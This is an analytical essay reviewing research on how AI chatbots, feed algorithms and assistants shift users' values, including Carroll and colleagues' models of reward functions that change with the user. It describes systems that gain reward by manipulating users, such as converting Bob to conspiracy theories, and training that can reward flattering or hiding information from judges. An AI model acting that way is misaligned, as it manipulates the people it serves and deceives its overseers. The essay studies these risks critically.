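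The researchers told both persuasive chatbots to appeal to the same value, fiscal conservatism, without naming it. One was to stress lower deficits, and the other protecting essential spending. A participant who cared about careful use of public money could therefore have moved in either direction because she changed her view of what that value required, without caring about it any more or less.

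Participants also rated spending on national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. If the conversation had made people value safety more in general, their support for spending on national security or crime prevention would probably have risen too. This kind of check can distinguish a changed value from a changed answer, and here it found no sign of a changed value.

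Wise and colleagues also report a "backfire effect", in which people moved away from a chatbot that challenged their politics, but the evidence for it is thin. They count 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the pro-spending chatbot as examples, even though these 32 kept their original rating. Only 7 of the 62 (11 per cent) lowered their rating, compared with 13 per cent of liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 raised their rating after talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, and 9 of 35 did so after talking to the neutral one.

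The researchers ran this experiment in 2024 with models that are now old, and newer ones may argue better. They also excluded 178 of the 514 people they recruited, because of connection errors, too few messages or unfinished surveys. If people who disliked a chatbot's arguments were more likely to give up, the results would overstate how persuasive it was.

### What users ask Claude to judge

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what people bring to a chatbot of their own accord, whereas experiments show how a chatbot can affect people who are paid to talk to it. It covers 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, other Claude models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries.

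One of the things they looked for was "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users hand over moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to the AI. They rated it on four levels:

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | She sometimes asks for its opinion but keeps the final say |
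| Moderate | She regularly asks it to decide what is right, for example whether she is a good person |
| Severe | She systematically leaves moral judgement to it |

Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an unofficial summary of the study, puts the figure at roughly 1 in 2,100. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily.

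Sharma and colleagues give rates by topic only for all kinds of distortion combined, which also include false beliefs about reality and leaving one's actions to the AI. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those about society and culture or about health. The rate was below 1 per cent in software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use.

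In 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements, users most often wanted Claude to judge someone in their lives. They asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves had been wrong in an argument, and Claude often answered confidently, calling people "toxic" or "narcissistic". Nearly all these users had asked for such judgements, and few objected to the answers.

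Users also seemed to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. But we don't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Ratings were well below average in conversations where users' own words, often expressions of regret, suggested that a distorted value judgement had actually occurred.

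The study measured the potential for distortion and didn't follow users to see whether their values changed. A woman who asks Claude whether her husband treats her badly might accept a poor answer and still value loyalty and respect as much as before. In the main sample, the researchers found no case in which a user's value judgement had demonstrably been distorted. This is weak reassurance, because they could count such a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had drifted would see no problem to mention.

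The scale could also miss the effect that Rahman and colleagues found. Their chatbots offered considerations on both sides and left the decision to the participant, which is close to the scale's description of "none". The scale identifies users who defer to the AI, but people may shift without deferring.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and outsiders can't check the conversations. It had a commercial interest in finding low rates, but it also published some unflattering results, including an apparent rise in these patterns during 2025 that it couldn't explain. More than 95 per cent of the automatic ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating counted as agreeing with a "severe" one. Sharma and colleagues released their instructions for classifying conversations, so other companies could repeat the study on their own assistants.

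### Social media feeds

Feed experiments last longer than chatbot experiments, and they take place on platforms that people already use. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic feed, which selects posts for each user, or a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. They paid participants to keep the assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final sample contained 4,965 people.

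Of these, about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on a combined index of political opinions, compared with those who stayed. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They were also more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other side didn't change.

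How highly people rank crime as a priority seems closer to a value than their opinion of one politician, but the ranking may change while their values stay the same. Someone who sees more posts about crime may come to believe that it is rising, and then rank it higher because she cares about safety as much as before. The algorithm showed people more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional media, so it probably also changed the information they saw about crime. To tell a change in values from a change in beliefs, the researchers would have needed to ask participants what they thought was happening to crime.

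Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the political opinions of people who had been using it. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election had found the same. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the algorithm's effects persist after exposure stops. They suggest, plausibly, that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed.

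This is indirect evidence of persistence. People who began on the chronological feed were using a non-default setting, and may simply have been easier to influence than those who began on the algorithm. A direct test would switch people to the algorithm for seven weeks, switch them back, and question them again some months later.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a more targeted change to the feed. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, the researchers used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X. According to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the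 other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points cooler. This is compatible with the finding that X's own algorithm left hostility unchanged, because Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts. The experiment shows that an attitude can shift within days, but it was short and measured feelings about a party rather than values.

One of the researchers behind the seven-week experiment told PsyPost that its effects were small by the usual conventions (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026). But the researcher added that people have used such feeds for years, and that researchers rarely have the time or money to observe users for more than a couple of weeks.

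### What years of use might do

These experiments give good evidence that AI systems can shift people's answers within minutes and their political opinions within weeks. None followed users' values for as long as a year, and the short-term results are compatible with very different long-term ones. Suppose each conversation permanently shifts a user's values by 0.001 standard deviations. No ordinary experiment could detect a shift that small, but a user who had one conversation a day, with every shift in the same direction, would move by about 1.8 standard deviations in five years. If each shift instead disappears within an hour, five years of daily use might have no lasting effect.

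A brief shift in values can also have permanent results if someone makes a big decision while it lasts. If an assistant got Ana thinking about her career for twenty minutes, and she withdrew her adoption application then, she would still become the childless Ana, with whatever values that life brought, even if her values were back to normal by the evening. Something similar may have happened on X, where following an account took a second and affected what people saw for weeks.

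Researchers could find out how common such lasting changes are with a panel study built on a survey like the Dutch one. They would measure people's values at least twice before changing anything, to see how much the answers vary anyway. They would then ask again every year for five or ten years, never straight after a conversation with an AI system. They would include questions about facts and about real choices, such as donations and how people spend their time. With participants' permission, they would also record how often people used AI systems and for what.

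Comparing heavy users with light users wouldn't show whether AI systems change people's values. Someone who is lonely or questioning her religion may talk to an assistant more for that reason, and her values might have changed without the assistant. So researchers would have to assign something at random, such as a free subscription for half the participants, but many of the others would use AI systems anyway, which would make any effect much harder to see.

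To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a study usually needs about 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)² people in each group. For a difference of 0.1, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group. But if the free subscription raised the share of regular users by only 30 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 on each new user would appear as an average difference of 0.03 between the groups. The researchers would then need about 17,400 people in each group, before allowing for dropouts.

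Researchers could recruit people who already use an assistant and randomly vary how it behaves. One version might give its opinion whenever users asked for a moral verdict, while the other might first ask what they thought. If the two groups' values diverged over several years, the difference in the assistant's behaviour would be the likely cause. If they didn't, both versions could still have changed people's values in the same way. Checking this would require a comparison group that rarely used AI systems, and such people may soon be hard to find. Even they would be exposed to AI's influence indirectly, through news, feeds and friends.

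## Which values an assistant should serve when its user changes

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use her case to ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. If Alice only has a craving, she may still value her health as much as before, and the assistant would serve her values by refusing. But if she has decided that she would rather enjoy her food than live as long as possible, the assistant would be enforcing values she has given up.

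The assistant may also have caused the change. In another version of the story, its designers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and the training favoured soothing her worries about her health over encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

### A model in which the user can change

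Engineers usually train such systems with a reward function, a rule that scores the outcome of each step the system takes. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest total score. The reward function normally stays fixed, but Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the user's state of mind, which can change by itself or through the system's actions.

In symbols, s is the state of the world, a is the system's action and θ is the user's state of mind. The model adds θ in two places:

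- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the user to state of mind θ′, given where both were and what the system did.
- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the score that someone in state of mind θ gives to that step.

If the system plans over H steps, which is called its horizon, its total score is:

the sum, from t = 0 to H − 1, of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

The formula doesn't specify which θ to use. Decision theory has the same gap when a person's utilities change, but here the system can also affect the user's future states of mind. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and emotions in θ as well as preferences, so the model alone can't distinguish Alice's craving from a real change in her values.

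### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he returns to his natural outlook. He scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 when he has his natural outlook and at 100 when he is a conspiracy theorist. We can suppose doing nothing scores 0.

Now suppose the system adds up Bob's approval at each moment. If it always shows him the theories, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten. With a horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is therefore to convert him and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have much the same objective, with clicks as the scores. Nobody has to intend the conversion, because in training Bob's tastes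 are just another part of the world that affects the total.

Bob's preference about the whole policy also depends on which outlook he has. With his natural outlook, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he would come to like them, but as a conspiracy theorist he wants it always to show them, even if he would lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by every outlook the user could have.

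They add that a different story can fit the same numbers and prompt the opposite intuition. Suppose the system gets Bob to practise the piano, which he hates at first and then loves. Most people would think better of that system, though the scores are identical. So our objection to the original story must be to something the scores leave out, such as the false beliefs behind Bob's new tastes.

### Derek and the poetry

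Designers could try to protect Bob by scoring every step by the values he started with. This works if he starts with his natural outlook. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he likes, it will go on showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will win him back. This is lock-in, where a system holds a person or society to the values they had when it learned them. Relearning Bob's preferences every few months might not help, since by then he would ask for more of the same.

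Serving someone's initial values can also change those values. In Carroll and colleagues' adaptation of a story by Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that serves his initial values will push him to become a poet. Once he is one, he dislikes it and scores each time step at −10, but the assistant keeps him writing poetry. After 100 steps, his scores total −1,000, even though everything is going well by his initial values.

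The assistant does not quite follow the view that present values decide. On that view, Derek may give up poetry as soon as he no longer wants it, just as the older Russian nobleman may try to get his land back. The assistant goes wrong because it keeps treating the values Derek had on one day as his present values. If it instead adopted his new values as soon as he had them, it would let him stop, but it could then also gain by changing them, as Bob's system did.

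### Why changing the horizon doesn't remove the problem

Converting Bob gains nothing over two steps, so one might limit the system to a short planning horizon. This prevents some kinds of influence. If it takes twenty conversations to change a user's politics, a system trained over a horizon of ten can't learn how to do it. A short horizon also leaves less time to make up the initial loss from changing someone.

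Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for simple cases with two outlooks, where the system's action is certain to change the user permanently. A system that adds up momentary approval will cause the change if its horizon is long enough and the user's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it. Even a tiny advantage is enough over a long horizon. If a change loses 100 points at first but raises every later score by 1, the gains make up for the loss after 100 steps.

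The same effect appears if we treat Ana's ratings as yearly scores and let her rate the first year of parenthood by her present values. Over two years, adoption scores 4 + 9 = 13 and childlessness scores 14. Over three years, adoption scores 22 and childlessness 21. An assistant that added up her approval would leave her alone if it planned two years ahead and steer her towards adoption if it planned three.

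A system with a short planning horizon can miss the later harm of influencing its user. Suppose a user scores a clickbait headline 10 and an honest one 8, but loses trust after falling for clickbait and scores everything afterwards 5. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, but one that looks two steps ahead chooses honesty, because 8 + 8 is more than 10 + 5. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon to prevent slow persuasion may therefore increase clickbait, while lengthening it to prevent clickbait may increase slow persuasion.

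### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose user can change. For each one, the table's third column gives the closest of the five views about Ana, though the match is often loose.

| Objective | Whose values score each step | Nearest view | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that step | The values of every period count | Converts Bob |
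| Final reward | The user's at the end | Later values can be better informed | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Present values decide | Locks Bob in and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had at that step without the system | How the change came about | Gives up on helping people to better values, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
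| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | How the change came about | Often allows little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's at that step, ignoring all later steps | None | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | True values beneath the changes | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can lead the user away from it |
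| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to hold | The values of every period count | Often allows only doing nothing |

Real-time reward resembles Pettigrew's weighted sum with equal weights, except that each self rates only the steps it lives through. It also shares the problem of the later self who is easy to please, and the problem is worse here because the system is doing the pleasing. Final reward assumes that people judge best in retrospect, but a system that chooses what Bob sees also chooses which later Bob will judge it. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people read a model's answers and say which they prefer. Unless the designers take precautions, this training can reward a model for flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

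Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward are meant to stop the system from gaining by changing its user. But both depend only on whether the system caused a change, not on whether the change was good or came about fairly. If Bob's cousin would have converted him anyway, a system using natural shifts reward would serve his new taste for conspiracy theories. Under constrained real-time reward, a tutoring system couldn't lead a pupil to love history unless the pupil would have come to love it without the system. In Ammann's account, by contrast, whether a change is legitimate depends on how far the person directed it and whether they could have stopped it.

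Privileged reward includes coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more. Carroll and colleagues find nothing wrong with serving the privileged values if they are the right ones. But the right values are hard to find. Ana's imaginary adviser, for example, could recommend either life depending on which she sampled first.

The eight objectives disagree about Ana's choice. Suppose she will stay childless unless the assistant persuades her to adopt. Final reward favours adoption, and so does real-time reward over three years or more. Initial reward, natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward, myopic reward and ParetoUD all favour childlessness, and privileged reward depends on which version of Ana somebody picks. The majority for childlessness depends on what would happen if the assistant did nothing, because three of the five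 objectives measure everything against that outcome. If Ana had already signed the papers and would adopt unless the assistant talked her out of it, natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD would all favour adoption, even though her ratings would be the same.

### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and it deserves a closer look because it doesn't require anyone to decide which values are right. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if every self the user could become likes its expected result at least as much as the result of doing nothing:

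EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing; θ), for every θ the user could reach

"EU" is the expected total score according to that self's values. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This allows the system some influence over the user's values. For example, a tutor may teach a child to read, even though reading will change what she cares about, if she would be glad to be able to read both as she is now and as anyone she might become.

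Doing nothing always passes, since no self can think it worse than doing nothing. In Bob's case it is the only option that passes, because his natural self objects to every conspiracy theory. One objecting self is enough to rule out a policy, so the rule gets stricter as the number of possible selves grows. If each self independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving a policy, ten selves would all approve it about 35 per cent of the time, and fifty about 0.5 per cent of the time. Real selves would agree more often, since they have much in common, but an assistant that talks to someone every day for years could lead that person to a great many outlooks.

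The rule gives a veto to every self that some policy could produce, including selves that only manipulation would produce. Those selves should probably have no veto. Suppose Bob, with his natural outlook, would like the system to check facts for him. Manipulation could turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would hate this, so the rule forbids the fact-checking even if nobody ever shows Bob a conspiracy theory. Designers could limit the veto to selves that come about fairly, but they would then need the account of legitimate change that the rule was meant to avoid.

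Doing nothing can also be hard to define in practice, as Carroll and colleagues accept. When Alice asks for fast food, an assistant that does nothing has in effect refused her and sided with her earlier self. Carroll and colleagues also say that if no action would be unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. This advice is reasonable for a feed that might convert Bob, but it doesn't help with an assistant that Alice already uses.

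This assumes that we know every self's scores and how each action would change the user. In practice, a system would have to learn both from people's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues think the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the selves would still disagree even if the system had perfect knowledge. They still don't think the problem is hopeless, because people help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

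### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing AI systems to meet the standards of their role instead of satisfying preferences. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards for that job, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which they think society will have to settle collectively. They suggest that a good assistant is unsure what its user wants and doesn't assume that her wishes in one setting carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it doesn't pretend to know which option is better, but helps her choose with the best information available. It sometimes puts her values ahead of her immediate requests, and it lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, and might refuse to help her harm them.

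They argue that chatbot training already works partly this way. When people compare a model's answers, they usually say which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would personally want, so their judgements are evidence about a standard for good answers. Designers could therefore train a model on people's judgements about how a good assistant behaves when a user changes her mind.

This approach suits Alice's case in one respect, because different roles call for different responses. If she had signed up for a diet service that promised to hold her to her plan, it could reasonably make her wait a day before cancelling, since most cravings would pass in that time but a real change of values would not. A supermarket's ordering system should not refuse her. For a general assistant, though, the approach's suggestions conflict. Respect for her autonomy favours ordering the food, while putting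 her values before her immediate requests favours reminding her of her health, or even refusing. The ideal includes both considerations without ranking them, much as Pettigrew's formula leaves the weights open.

The proposal also depends on distinguishing acceptable changes from manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues refer to Ammann for that distinction. The objections to Ammann's view therefore apply here too, including the worry that people will see manipulation mainly in changes they dislike. Even an assistant that carefully avoids taking sides may temporarily shift its user's answers, as chatbots did in tests by Rahman and colleagues.

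### Limits on how a user may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that assistants will change their users and propose limits on how. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The system would estimate what makes the user's life go well and try to improve her well-being, by that estimate, over the whole course of their interaction. It would have to do so within five constraints:

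| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the user's dissatisfaction with how things went stays below a limit |
| Bounded influence | The user's preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a comparison policy |
| Epistemic integrity | The user's factual mistakes about things that affect her preferences aren't expected to grow |
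| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what the user wants, the more it protects her future options |

Reflective endorsement alone would have the same weakness as final reward. Alice is satisfied with her guilt-free burgers, and Bob would endorse his conversion after becoming a conspiracy theorist. Harman's argument also applies, since a user can reasonably be glad of a change that was not good. The result also depends on when the system asks the user. A parent might regret adopting after six months of bad nights and be glad of it after six years. Kanwal and Tran fix a single date only for simplicity.

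The other constraints can rule out some of these cases. An assistant that soothed Alice by telling her that fast food was harmless would violate epistemic integrity, and so would a system that taught Bob false theories. A system that got Bob to practise the piano would not, so the constraint distinguishes two systems that have the same score. But it covers only factual mistakes. If the assistant kept talking about how short life is until Alice cared less about her health, she might not believe anything false.

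Bounded influence would limit that kind of persuasion, but it would limit good influence too. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing the user with how she would have developed without intervention is a poor standard if she was heading for addiction or violence. They suggest choosing a comparison that suits the setting, such as comparing a tutoring system with a human tutor. Somebody then has to decide how much influence is normal. The limit could also fail to stop slow drift if designers reset the baseline every year to the user's current values. Ten permitted shifts of 0.2 standard deviations in the same direction would add up to 2 standard deviations, more than any average change in the Dutch or German studies.

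Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to measure conflict between the layers and where to set each limit. They present their constraints as one possible set and say that each choice involves a moral judgement, so two designers could adopt the whole framework and still build assistants that treat Alice differently.

### Keeping the record up to date

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, are more worried about lock-in. They work at Google DeepMind and study it with equations and simulations, without data from real users. In their model, everyone has a personal assistant that keeps a record of their values. The user's values, V, move towards whatever suits current social conditions, E. The assistant's record, M, follows the user's values, but the assistant also pulls the user back towards the record. For a single user, the rates of change are:

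- change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
- change in M = λ(V − M)

Here w is how quickly the user learns from her surroundings, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls her back. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength". The name is confusing because α measures the assistant's influence on the user, not how well it serves her.

If social conditions change at a steady rate, the user ends up a fixed distance behind them. Measured in time steps, her lag is (1 + α/λ) ÷ w. The table uses their default values of 0.05 for w and 0.1 for α:

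| The assistant's updating rate, λ | How far the user lags behind |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 steps |
| 0.5 | 24 steps |
| 0.1 (their default) | 40 steps |
| 0.01 | 220 steps |

The assistant's pull always makes the lag worse, but updating its record quickly removes most of the extra lag. In simulations with 1,000 users, recovery from a sudden change in conditions also took much longer when the pull was strong and updating was slow. The user may not notice the problem, because she judges the assistant by whether its record matches her values, and the gap between the two doesn't depend on how strongly the assistant pulls her back. Both can be out of date and still agree, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

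Lock-in can also spread to society. In an extension of the model, social conditions depend partly on people's values, so assistants that slow changes in their users' values also slow changes in those conditions. If conditions respond to people's values as fast as people learn from conditions, society changes at half the speed that outside forces such as new technology would otherwise produce. With assistants at the default settings, it changes at a third of that speed.

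These results follow from the assumption that assistants pull people towards their old values, which the experiments on real users don't establish. In several of those experiments, people moved away from their earlier answers. The model also leaves out assistants that gain by changing their users, so it doesn't cover Bob's problem. If a system turned him into a conspiracy theorist and immediately updated its record of his values, that record would be fully up to date.

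Fast updating also makes it harder to tell lasting changes from passing ones. If λ is 0.5, one evening's craving moves the assistant's record halfway to the values of someone who doesn't care about her health, compared with a tenth of the way if λ is 0.1. Much of the year-to-year change that surveys measure is probably noise, which a fast-updating assistant would follow too. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that quick adjustments could make the system swing back and forth.

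Tomašev and colleagues also test an assistant that relaxes its pull whenever its user has fallen behind, and this works well in their simulations. But the assistant has to know which values suit current conditions, and in their model moving towards those values is always an improvement. They acknowledge that this can be false, for example when a society is abandoning protections for human rights, and that holding on to old values might then protect people. The same could be true of Alice. If everyone around her lived on fast food, this assistant would treat her wish to eat well as a sign that she had fallen behind, and would give less weight to the instruction she gave it when she was worried about her health.
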